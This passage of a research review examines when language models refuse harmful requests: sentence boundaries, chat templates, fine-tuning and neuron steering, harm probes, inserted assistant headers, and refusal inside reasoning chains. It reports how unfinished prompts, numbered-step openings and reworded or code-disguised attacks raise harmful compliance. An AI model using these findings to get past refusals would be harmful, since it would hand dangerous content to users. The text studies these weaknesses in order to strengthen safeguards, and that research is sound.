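Late refusals were therefore common in some models, despite the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. The difference between the two Llama models suggests that chat and safety training produced the late refusals. But with the weaker ending, the share was about 11% for the instruction-tuned model and 13% for the base model, so any effect of training on late refusals depended heavily on how the sentence had begun.

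### Does a new turn count as a fresh start?

Software can pass a prompt to a model as plain text to continue, or wrap it in the chat template. The template puts an assistant header between the user's unfinished sentence and the response. The model can then start a new sentence immediately, so the unfinished one should have less effect.

| Harmful responses | Complete question | Unfinished question |
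|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

The prediction holds for the instruction-tuned Llama. Its gap fell from 25 percentage points to 1.5, which is within the sampling error for 210 complete questions. The header seems to give this model much the same opportunity to refuse as a full stop does.

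By contrast, the template made Qwen3-4B less safe on both kinds of question and widened the gap between them to 23 points. Grammar did not force Qwen to finish the user's sentence, so some other effect of the unfinished wording must have contributed. Kim and colleagues emphasise that unfinished questions produced more harm in every comparison, but the Llama result suggests that the danger can be very small in an ordinary chat.

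### Does a later full stop mean a later refusal?

Lindsey et al. and Kim et al. both found that delaying the end of a sentence can delay refusal. Kim et al. tested this with an instruction that also called for a longer answer, so some of the delay in their study may come from a general push to continue.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) gives examples from three small open models in which the tendency to refuse jumps at the ends of sentences, but those sentences are in the prompt, not the model's response. A model's preference for a refusal word naturally rises wherever a new sentence can start, so the jumps could come from a stronger inclination to refuse or simply from the sentence boundary.

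### Training a model to break off

If models refuse late because they finish their sentences, one remedy is to train them to refuse mid-sentence. Kim and colleagues tried this on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They built 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts with three kinds of ending from a separate dataset and paired them with immediate refusals. They then trained the model on these pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

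Only one of the three kinds of ending greatly reduced both harmful output and refusal distance. Among endings absent from the training data, one improved, but most of the others led to more harmful responses and later refusals. The model improved more on complete questions than on the unfinished ones it had trained on.

Kim and colleagues think the model learned to associate refusal with distinctive wording. An ending that rarely appears in harmless text can serve as a shortcut for recognizing a harmful prompt, but a common phrase is little help in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers also suggest that refusing abruptly conflicts with the model's tendency to write coherent text.

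The training format may be part of the problem. In the paper's example, the unfinished sentence is in an instruction field and the refusal is in a separate response field. This teaches the model to refuse at the start of a new field after an unfinished prompt, but gives it no example of breaking off a sentence it is writing. That would help explain why the benefit carried over to complete questions better than to other unfinished ones.

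On Qwen3-4B, the same approach made refusals come sooner, but it also raised the share of harmful responses and lowered the quality of the text. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in style. Qwen tended to handle harmful requests by reinterpreting them safely, and training imposed explicit refusals instead. They did not train Qwen on examples in its own style, which would have tested this explanation. The result shows that refusal distance alone can be misleading, since a model can refuse sooner when it refuses and still produce harmful text more often.

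Researchers have tried other ways of training models to recover later in a response, and some have worked better. Kim and colleagues tested one narrow training method, and its failure doesn't mean that models can't learn to stop mid-sentence.

### Changing the neurons linked to sentence ends

Kim and colleagues also intervened on the network directly. They looked for neurons, the individual units in a layer, whose activity rose around full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and called those with a correlation of at least 0.25 termination neurons. In the workshop version, the number of these neurons peaked at the token just before the punctuation mark, so the network's activity reflected the end of the sentence before it came.

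The researchers then multiplied the activity of these neurons while Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were responding. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged. When they raised the factor from 0.25 to 2, the models gave more immediate refusals and less harmful output. At a factor of 4, refusals fell and the models produced unrelated text. A strong push towards ending sentences therefore didn't make the models safer in any useful sense, because it disrupted the whole response.

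This is the most direct evidence that the mechanism for ending sentences affects refusal, but it doesn't show why. Ending a sentence sooner would bring forward both the safety check, if there is one, and the first place where a refusal fits grammatically.

A second set, the continuation neurons, is harder to interpret. The researchers compared a model's activity when it was told to keep writing with its activity when it was told to stop if a request was harmful, and kept the neurons that were active only in the first case. Amplifying these neurons increased harmful responses. However, only the second instruction mentioned harm, so the neurons may reflect that difference as well as the difference between continuing and stopping.

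The results on XSTest support this suspicion. Reducing the continuation neurons' activity to a quarter made the model refuse more harmful questions and had little effect on harmless ones. Amplifying their activity made the model answer more questions of both kinds. The effect on complete, harmless questions would be hard to explain if the neurons controlled only the ends of sentences. Kim and colleagues conclude that the neurons suppress refusal broadly.

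The side effects were not always small either. At a factor of 4, Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.8% to 35.5%. Gemma's score barely changed, but it started at 24.2%, about the same as random guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have detected any damage.

### Can grammar explain the timing?

The grammatical explanation needs no safety check at all. Let b(t) be the chance that a new sentence starts at token t, and let r(t) be the chance that such a sentence is a refusal. If every refusal is a new sentence, the chance that a refusal begins at token t is

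h(t) = b(t) × r(t).

Suppose r is 0.5 throughout a response, while b is 0.98 after a full stop and 0.001 elsewhere. The chance of a refusal is then 49% after a full stop and 0.05% elsewhere. It is almost a thousand times higher at the end of a sentence, even though the model is equally inclined to refuse everywhere.

It is plausible that refusals wait for the end of a sentence, because they are usually blunt statements such as "I cannot help", which are hard to attach to the middle of a sentence about something else. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models refused explicitly in 90% of cases and began with a softening explanation in only 3%. Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers, which more often began with "The" or "To".

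They also had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer hazardous questions with a single letter, and this format suppressed refusal. Partway through the network, the prediction jumped to the correct letter, whether or not the model usually refused the same question in open-ended form. When the models could write freely, the tendency to refuse built up gradually over the layers. The pattern was the same in biology, chemistry and computer security, so the subject matter does not explain it. A model's inclination to refuse can evidently depend on whether the format leaves room for a refusal.

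Grammar also seems to keep a refusal going once it has started. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal report of early results, Chen and Lindsey describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless safety question about a weapon. After it began to refuse, the model described the question as a request to make the weapon. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model's next words described the real topic correctly. The opening of the sentence had constrained the rest of it, just as the opening of a harmful sentence did in the earlier case. The delay in harmful answers is therefore less likely to come from anything specific to safety.

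The mid-sentence refusals in the Haiku study also support the grammatical explanation. The model started refusing before the sentence ended when it could add the refusal as a natural clause, and rarely did so when it was partway through a list of details.

Grammar alone doesn't explain some results as easily. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the effect of an unfinished question varied greatly with how it ended. Questions that ended by introducing a correction were safer than complete questions, perhaps because a refusal follows a correction naturally. But questions that ended by introducing numbered steps were among the least safe, even though a step can be a complete sentence, after which a model could refuse. The expectation of a procedure probably mattered more than the grammar in these cases.

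The experiment on "new sentence" features is also ambiguous. The full stop was still in the text when the model continued its harmful answer, so a refusal would have been grammatical, which suggests that the end of a sentence normally does more than allow one. But without those features, the model may have processed the position as if it were still inside a sentence, in which case grammar could explain the result.

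### An experiment that could separate grammar from a safety check

In most text, full stops and opportunities to start a sentence occur together, so an experiment has to separate them. Four kinds of position would do this.

| | A new sentence can start here | A new sentence can't start here |
|---|---|---|
| **After a full stop** | An ordinary sentence end | The dot in an abbreviation or a decimal number |
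| **No full stop** | A break shown only by the layout, as after a heading | The middle of a phrase |

If grammar explains the timing, refusals should be about as likely after a heading as after a full stop when researchers match the harmful content that came before. If a check depends on punctuation, refusals should be more likely after the full stop. Researchers can also use the dot in an abbreviation to test whether the check responds to the mark itself or to the end of a complete thought, because only the first kind of check would make the model more likely to refuse there.

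If a model becomes more inclined to refuse in the middle of a sentence, an ordinary refusal can't show it, because a refusal would be ungrammatical there. The experiment therefore needs a signal that doesn't have to fit the sentence. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) introduces a special token for controlling refusals, and a similar token could provide this signal. Researchers could train a model to produce the token at varied points in harmful text, then measure its probability at every position. The training positions would have to be unrelated to punctuation, since otherwise the model could learn to produce the token after full stops. This training would also change the model, so the result might not describe the original one. A probe of the original model's activations would avoid that problem, but it could detect that the model recognizes harm even when the model has no tendency to refuse.

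A simpler measurement would restart the model from many points in a response and let it refuse as it normally does. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does this with models that write out their reasoning. It cuts the reasoning after each sentence, has the model finish it ten times from each cut, and compares how harmful the answers are. Cutting after every token instead would show how harmfulness changes within a sentence.

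Ten completions per token would be too few. Where the chance of refusal is 5%, as at the comma in the Haiku response, ten completions would contain no refusal about 60% of the time. Estimating that chance to within a standard error of one percentage point would take about 475 completions per token, which is feasible for a small model and a modest number of responses.

The experiment should also include changes of direction unrelated to safety, such as when a model starts to explain a sum incorrectly and then corrects itself. If these cluster after full stops as strongly as refusals do, there is little reason to think sentence ends trigger a special check for harm. If refusals cluster more strongly, grammar would not fully explain the pattern.

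### Clauses, line breaks, lists and code

The end of a clause seems to act as a weaker boundary than the end of a sentence. In the Haiku response, the harmful details were likely to continue until a comma or a full stop, and the model had a small chance of refusing after an earlier comma. Anthropic also found a feature in the same model that is active very often and responds to possible ends of both sentences and clauses, so the network represents the two together to some extent. Kim and colleagues counted only full stops, question marks and exclamation marks as endings, so a refusal after a comma would count as coming before the end of the sentence. Their results therefore can't show how much clause ends matter.

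What a model computes at a line break can affect text several words later. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the second line's rhyme word were active at the line break before that line. Changing these features there altered the rhyme, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, and it concerned rhyme, not safety.

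A more direct observation about refusal comes from *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries* (Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues, 2025), which reports that refusals in certain reasoning models often followed a double line break. But that break came at the very start of the models' reasoning, so the pattern may reflect the start of the output more than the end of a paragraph.

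List items may be separated by a line break with no full stop, and the number of the next item creates a strong expectation of more content. A model could refuse between items without breaking a sentence, but the list format may discourage it. The evidence so far concerns only how a list begins, so it doesn't show whether refusals begin between items. Openings with numbered steps were among the least safe in the open models, but in GPT-4o they produced the lowest average harmfulness of all nine kinds of opening, at 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect of the format evidently depends on the model.

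Code would provide a clearer test, because it contains many dots that don't end sentences. If punctuation itself triggered a check, models should be more likely to refuse after those dots. If refusals need a place where the model can write a sentence, they should appear mainly in comments, in text that the program displays, or after the code has ended. A program can be harmful even when no single line is, so researchers would need to compare points where the model had already written a similar amount of harmful material.

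## Does a model recognise harm before it acts on it?

A model that stops a harmful response at the end of a sentence may have detected the harm at that point, or detected it earlier and kept writing. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations. These often contain information about harm well before the model refuses, and sometimes when it never refuses.

### How a probe reads activations

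At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Researchers choose w and b using labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. As a check, they may also train it on shuffled labels, which should leave it no better than chance.

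A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe finds. For example, a network could have an activation that is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but that the later layers don't use. A probe could classify every request correctly from that activation, yet changing it would have no effect on the output. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the harmful examples are all about weapons and the harmless ones are all about cooking, the probe may have learned only to tell the topics apart.

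To test whether a model uses the information about harm in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Zhao and colleagues did this with two directions, which are patterns of change in the activations. One distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and the other distinguishes refused from accepted ones. They gave models harmless requests and asked whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the models use the information, because a general push towards refusing would be unlikely to produce "Certainly".

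Pushing in the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues interpret as an unchanged judgement. This result is weaker, since "No" is also a natural word for a model that is being pushed to refuse. The researchers told a reader that this direction may elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

They also found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt left out the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. The models still received the whole instruction, so those tokens seem to help models refuse requests they have recognised as harmful.

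### Which parts of the network carry the information?

Weng and colleagues traced this step in October 2026. Each layer of a transformer adds twice to a running total called the residual stream. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, adds its output. If x is the total entering a layer, a the attention update and m the MLP update, the total becomes x + a and then x + a + m.

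The researchers trained separate probes on the attention and MLP updates in 18 base models and their 18 chat-trained versions. The models were from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, the attention probes performed better than the MLP probes in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in the early layers. MLP updates also contained information about harm, but adding them to the residual stream did not generally make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate. The MLP updates may largely repeat information that attention has already supplied.

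To measure the push towards refusal, Weng and colleagues applied their refusal score, which compares the model's support for refusal words and compliance words, partway through the network. They treated the residual stream at that point as if it were the final layer's output. The refusal writing score of an update is the change it causes:

writing score = refusal score after the update − refusal score before it.

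A module that promoted "I" and "Sorry" for every request would have a high writing score without responding to harm. So the researchers subtracted the average score for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and summed the differences over all layers. By this measure, the MLPs pushed towards refusal more than attention did in all 18 chat models.

Each score is a before-and-after difference, so the attention and MLP totals add up to the whole change across the network. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's totals just before the answer were −1.94 for attention and 16.73 for the MLPs. Every prompt ends with the same formatting token, so the starting scores are equal and cancel out, leaving a final gap of about 14.8 between harmful and harmless requests. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the typical odds of a refusal word against a compliance word were more than two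 million times higher for harmful requests.

Chat and safety training increased the MLPs' total in all 18 pairs, but did not consistently make harm easier to read. The base models already contained information about harm, and training mainly taught them to act on it. This would help explain why base models often comply with harmful requests.

Training increased the total push more reliably than it moved the push to later layers. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models. But when Weng and colleagues gave the base and chat versions of six models the same plain-text input, the last quarter's share rose in only two pairs, while the total push still rose in all six.

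### Does the recognition cause the refusal?

Weng and colleagues next took attention updates from harmful requests and inserted them while the model was processing matched harmless requests, changing only the last position before the answer. If the refusal works through the MLPs, restoring the original MLP updates in later layers should undo the effect.

| Refusals of 100 harmless requests | Unchanged | Harmful attention updates inserted | Later MLP updates also restored |
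|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B, reasoning off | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B, reasoning on | 8 | 9 | 8 |

In the first two rows, information from the attention layers caused refusals, and most of these disappeared when the researchers restored the MLPs. This route is not very specific to particular MLP layers. In Gemma-4-12B, restoring the layers that the researchers had selected blocked 82% of the shift towards refusal, while restoring a random set of later MLP layers blocked 74%.

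The intervention had almost no effect when the models reasoned before answering. A likely reason is that it changed only one position, so the models could still read their written reasoning about the original, harmless request while writing the answer. The causal evidence therefore applies mainly to some models that answer immediately.

### When does the push towards refusal appear?

Weng and colleagues also tracked both measures over time in six models that can write out reasoning before their answer: the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 and the 2B, 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5. They took readings at the start of the model's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and just before the first word of the answer.

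The probes could detect harm at all six positions, but they did worse within the reasoning and recovered just before the answer. The researchers suggest that tokens within the reasoning must also represent the task at hand, which makes the harm signal relatively weaker.

The push towards refusal, by contrast, stayed weak at all three points within the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 for the MLPs just before the answer. With reasoning off, the median at that point was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention, so the jump does not require the model to write any reasoning first.

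One objection is that the push is measured with words that typically begin an answer, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot" for refusal and "Sure", "Here" and "First" for compliance. A model could be moving towards a refusal in its reasoning without being about to write any of these words, just as a model in mid-sentence may have no grammatical way to refuse.

The researchers repeated the measurement with three other word lists. One uses "I" as the refusal word, as Arditi and colleagues did, and the other two contain words typical of each model's own refusals and answers.

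| Push towards refusal from the MLPs | Qwen3-8B, highest of the three points in the reasoning | Qwen3-8B, before the answer | Qwen3-14B, highest of the three points in the reasoning | Qwen3-14B, before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 1.73 | 18.72 | 1.95 | 17.92 |
| "I" as the refusal word | −3.18 | 21.82 | −0.43 | 26.05 |
| Three words per list from the model's own responses | 0.59 | 21.91 | 1.26 | 21.89 |
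| Eight words per list from the model's own responses | 2.32 | 12.32 | 2.45 | 14.52 |

The jump appears every time, but the new lists don't resolve the objection because they also come from the openings of responses, the last two from the first eight tokens of visible answers. The results are convincing evidence that the models prepare a refusal opening when an answer is about to begin, but much weaker evidence that the models have no inclination to refuse earlier.

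The study also took no readings after the answer had begun, either at the ends of sentences or at the tokens between them. A second, smaller jump at the sentence ends would support the boundary hypothesis. A large push at the start could be followed by many kinds of behaviour later in the answer.

### What a second assistant header reveals

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured activations within the response. At regular intervals they inserted a second assistant header, the formatting that normally opens the model's turn, and trained a probe on the activations at one of the header's tokens. For comparison, they trained another probe on the activations at the last response token before the header.

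The study used about 33,000 conversations, cut each response to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens. Two thirds of the responses were benign, so labelling every response benign would have been right 67% of the time. In models from families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of new examples correctly. Probes on the last response token were much less accurate.

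Part of the gap between header and response tokens could arise because a header is always the same token, while the last token of a response could be almost any word. A probe on response tokens has to find the harm signal among the differences between words. A newline is a good control because it is also always the same. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B an inserted newline carried a much weaker signal than the header tokens, so being constant can't fully explain the header's advantage.

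A more serious doubt is that the probe could reach high accuracy by recognising one model's style rather than harm. All the harmful responses came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, while the benign ones came from two public collections. The probe also caught nearly all the harmful text in further tests, but these can't rule out the problem because that text came from the same model.

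Other tests are more reassuring. The probe detected nearly all harmful responses that attack prompts elicited from Gemma-2-9B, so it was not relying only on the GPT model's style. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. In both tests, however, the header could contain information from the user's request as well as the response. The clearest control would pair the same request with a harmful and a harmless answer by the same writer.

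The header also changed what the models did. When Zhang and colleagues let a model continue from it, the model usually refused, even after 500 tokens of harmful text in Gemma-2-9B. They inserted the header after fixed numbers of tokens, so it often interrupted a sentence. Evidently, a model can refuse without finishing its sentence if something else marks a fresh start.

### Do the two studies disagree?

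Weng and colleagues could detect harm before the response began. But Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and benign examples overlapped at that point and separated at the inserted header only as the response grew longer. The conflict could be due to differences in the two studies' questions and data.

| | Weng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels described | The user's request | The response |
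| Where the probes took readings | Up to the first word of the answer | At intervals during the first 500 response tokens |
| Examples | 100 harmful requests, each matched with a similarly worded harmless one | About 33,000 conversations, with harmful and benign responses from different sources |
| Main controls | Shuffled labels | The last response token, a newline and new test sets |

When a request is plainly harmful, a probe can detect the harm before the model has written anything. If the request is disguised or ambiguous, the harm may become clear only in the response. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues report also comes from a map that reduces thousands of activations to two dimensions, which can hide a difference that a probe would find.

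The first study matched wording, so its probes are less likely than the second study's to be detecting style, but its sample is small. When comparing layers, Weng and colleagues trained their probes on 70 pairs and tested them on 30. If a probe ranked 90% of harmful–harmless combinations correctly, the standard error would be about four percentage points. The second study has ample data but a weaker contrast between its two classes.

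Both studies find that harm is hard to read from an ordinary token in the middle of a text and much easier to read from formatting tokens at the start of a turn or an answer. Neither shows whether the end of an ordinary sentence is more like the mid-text tokens or the formatting tokens.

### Does the header reveal a judgement or prompt a new one?

Zhang and colleagues describe the header as unlocking a judgement that the model has already made. Because the network reads from left to right, adding the header can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so any information about the response available at the header must already have been in those activations. But the model may still need further computation to combine that information into a judgement. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had all the parts of the weapon's name but did not combine them before writing it.

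Chua and colleagues found evidence that a model can recognise harm before any header prompts it to. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to find a direction that distinguishes harmful text from benign text. They then examined three kinds of successful attack, including attacks that reworded the request and attacks that disguised it as code. In both of these, the harm signal was weak in the prompt, but it was strong in the response to reworded requests and moderate in the response to requests disguised as code.

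The averaging may explain why Zhang and colleagues found ordinary response tokens so uninformative. If every token carries the harm signal and the variation from one token to the next is independent, averaging over 32 tokens reduces that variation by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A header might reduce it in a similar way by drawing on many tokens through attention. Chua and colleagues also made the signal easier to see by measuring each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked.

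They report a strong refusal signal in some of these responses too, even though the model kept complying. They suggest that the signal came too late to change the response. It may also have been too weak, or the direction may measure something other than the probability of refusing.

For refusal, the evidence points more towards a new computation at the inserted header than towards a refusal already under way. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven features linked to refusal in Gemma-2 as it processed a harmful response. The features were almost inactive throughout the response and became active at the header. However, this was a single example, and the researchers had to interpret the chat model using features derived from the base model.

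The header also changes the task, because in Gemma's template the inserted tokens end the current turn and begin another. The harmful text becomes an earlier message, and the model can start a new response. Chat training has taught it to either refuse or comply at the start of a response.

Even at the header, a model can recognise harm without refusing. In a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen-7B, the header was less effective at restoring refusals, yet the probe on it still detected nearly all the harmful text. The most plausible explanation is that the response already contains evidence of harm, the header gathers it into a form that is easy to read, and safety training determines whether the model refuses.

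Researchers could test this by blocking the header's access to the response, the request, or individual sentences. If the harm signal remained when the header had access only to the final full stop, the model would have combined the evidence by the end of the sentence. If the signal appeared only when the header had access to many separate words, the model would be combining the evidence at the header.

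### Do full stops gather information?

A full stop has little meaning of its own, so a model could use the activations at that token to store a summary of the preceding text. If the summary recorded that the text was harmful, the model could use it when generating the first token of the next sentence, which would give the boundary hypothesis a mechanism.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found this kind of summary for positive and negative feeling. The researchers swapped activations between texts to measure how much the model's output depended on each position. In some cases, commas and full stops mattered about as much as the emotional phrases before them. Their importance relative to the phrase grew with distance, from 0.29 with no further tokens in between to 1.15 with 22.

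In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token, and scored each token by how well this worked. In several model families, punctuation and words such as "the" were among the best tokens to reconstruct from, and nouns were among the worst. This weakens the case that boundaries are special, because "the" usually comes in the middle of a clause.

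In the same study, removing punctuation from test questions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that hides facts in long texts. Removing common function words lowered the scores more, to 36.5% and 33.1%. Text without these tokens is also harder to read, so the drops don't show that the model stores summaries in them.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested storage more directly in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions, then set activations to zero. Punctuation is sufficient at a layer if the answers remain accurate when only its activations are kept, and necessary if the answers fail when only its activations are removed.

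Full stops and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, much of the result comes from the question mark, which was sufficient alone in the last five layers. This is unsurprising, because the question mark came at the end of the question, where the model had to produce its answer. Full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

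The researchers also replaced the activations at the first full stop with those from a different text, then asked the model about a fact from that text. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the replacement text jumped from about 20% to 60% at one layer, which suggests that the full stop briefly carried the content of its sentence. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect.

Full stops can therefore act as summaries in some models but not others, and none of these studies looked at harm. A test on the models in the refusal experiments would have to show that the full stop carries information about harm and that removing it makes the next sentence less likely to be a refusal.

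### Following the balance token by token

Another approach is to record how strongly a model leans towards refusal at every step of the response. In a 2026 preprint, Park, Park and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, did this for 720 harmful requests, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and three kinds of attack. Their margin at token t is

S(t) = average score of compliance words − average score of refusal words,

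where each average covers the ten highest-scoring tokens from a fixed list. The margin is positive when compliance words lead and negative when refusal words lead.

Successful and failed attacks differed within the first five tokens. The margin began positive and turned negative on average during the response in 40.0% of failed attacks, compared with 7.7% of successful ones. The table shows how well several measures distinguished the two outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column averages the results within each combination of model and attack.

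| Measure | All requests together | Average within each combination |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First token at which refusal words lead | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Standard refusal phrases in the response | 0.748 | 0.702 |

When all requests are pooled, the first five tokens appear to add a good deal of information to the margin measured before the response, but within a typical combination of model and attack they add almost nothing. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from differences between models and attacks, rather than from a decision that develops as the model writes. The averages are uncertain because some combinations contained only three successful attacks.

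Early readings of the margin may also reflect a refusal that has already begun instead of predicting one. Once a model has written "I cannot", words such as "help" and "assist" become more likely, and the refusal list contains tokens from phrases like these.

The word lists become harder to interpret later in a response. "Next" and "Step 1" count as signs of compliance, and "illegal" and "dangerous" as signs of refusal, but all of them can appear in a harmful answer. In one of the paper's Mistral-7B examples, refusal words overtook compliance words at token 42 of a successful attack, but the model did not refuse. The lists also worked poorly for Qwen, where the margin between the two lists moved in the opposite direction to a refusal signal in the activations in two of the three kinds of attack.

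In Llama, the two signals agreed well over the first few tokens, and the margin usually moved one token before the refusal signal in the middle layers. Park and colleagues suggest that each word the model writes affects its activations at the next step. So what looks like a growing internal decision to refuse may partly be the model's response to the refusal it has just started writing.

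## Does reasoning before the answer change when a model refuses?

Many newer models write reasoning before the answer that the user sees, and special tokens mark where this chain of thought begins and ends. An ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token after the prompt, whereas a reasoning model can first write hundreds of tokens about the request. It can still refuse at a second boundary, between the reasoning and the answer, before the user has read anything.

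Reasoning before the answer could let a model check for harm more continuously, because it can reconsider at any sentence. Or it could move the one important decision from the first token of the response to the first token of the answer. Weng and colleagues measured a jump in refusal words just before the answer, which fits the second possibility. Much of the other evidence comes from small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means DeepSeek trained them on text that the larger model wrote. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for these small models, so their results are safer to generalise to weakly aligned models than to reasoning models in general.

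### How much does the reasoning decide?

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether the reasoning affects the outcome. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, four open models wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. If one chain always leads to a refusal (a compliance score of 0) and another always leads to a full answer (a score of 1), the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each chain. If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, holding the chain fixed would not reduce the standard deviation.

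Holding the reasoning chain fixed reduced the variation in refusal in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, but this model refused so often that there was little variation to begin with. *Beyond a Single Direction* likewise found, in one distilled model, that refusal depends partly on the written reasoning.

The researchers then had the models resume their reasoning from the end of each sentence, to find which sentence decided the outcome. They used 32 requests per model for which different chains had led to opposite outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after a single sentence. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained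 to reason about safety policies, the variation fell more gradually. The selection left out requests that a model always refuses, so these results describe borderline cases.

### Does refusal tendency fall just before the answer?

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, reported a different pattern. They trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In weakly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off at about the height found in safer models of the same family, and then dropped over the last few tokens, which are the formatting tokens that close the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

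Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse and that something suppresses the intention at the end. The probe can't fully support this, because its examples of refusals all came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from general chat. It may therefore partly detect harmful topics, and the high scores during the reasoning could mean that a model recognized harm but was never likely to refuse.

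Two further experiments support the finding. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and refusals became more common, so in these models further reasoning made refusal less likely. They also looked for attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) that lowered the refusal score at the drop. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%, so these heads evidently affect refusal. But the method scales down a head's output at every position, so the result doesn't show that the effect comes from the closing tokens.

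The researchers also used the size of the drop to choose training data. Fine-tuning the distilled Llama on the 700 examples with the largest drops cut its harmful outputs on one test from 32.0% to 5.0%, while fine-tuning on the full set of about 40,000 cut them to 2.5%. The researchers did not test 700 examples picked at random, which might have done nearly as well as the 700 they chose.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, from June 2026, covers some newer models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measures how distinct reasoning that ends in refusal is from reasoning that ends in compliance, using the Fisher discriminant ratio. For a single measurement, this is

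J = (difference between the two groups' averages)² / (sum of their variances).

In all four models, J was high at the first token of the reasoning, low through the middle and high again towards the end. This is compatible with the earlier pattern but does not directly replicate it, because J measures the gap between two outcomes and not the level of either. For example, if the refusal score averaged 0.8 in both groups midway, then stayed at 0.8 before refusals and fell to 0.2 before harmful answers, J would be zero in the middle and high at the end. The high J at the start suggests that the request itself strongly influences the outcome.

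Unfinished reasoning still contains some information about whether the final answer will be safe. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes on partial reasoning from s1.1-7B could predict this. Their success depended on how much of the reasoning they were given and how far ahead they had to predict.

### A drop at the first token instead

By contrast, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the fall at the start of the reasoning. They compared three distilled reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same families, measuring how far each model's activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the non-reasoning models but dropped in the reasoning models.

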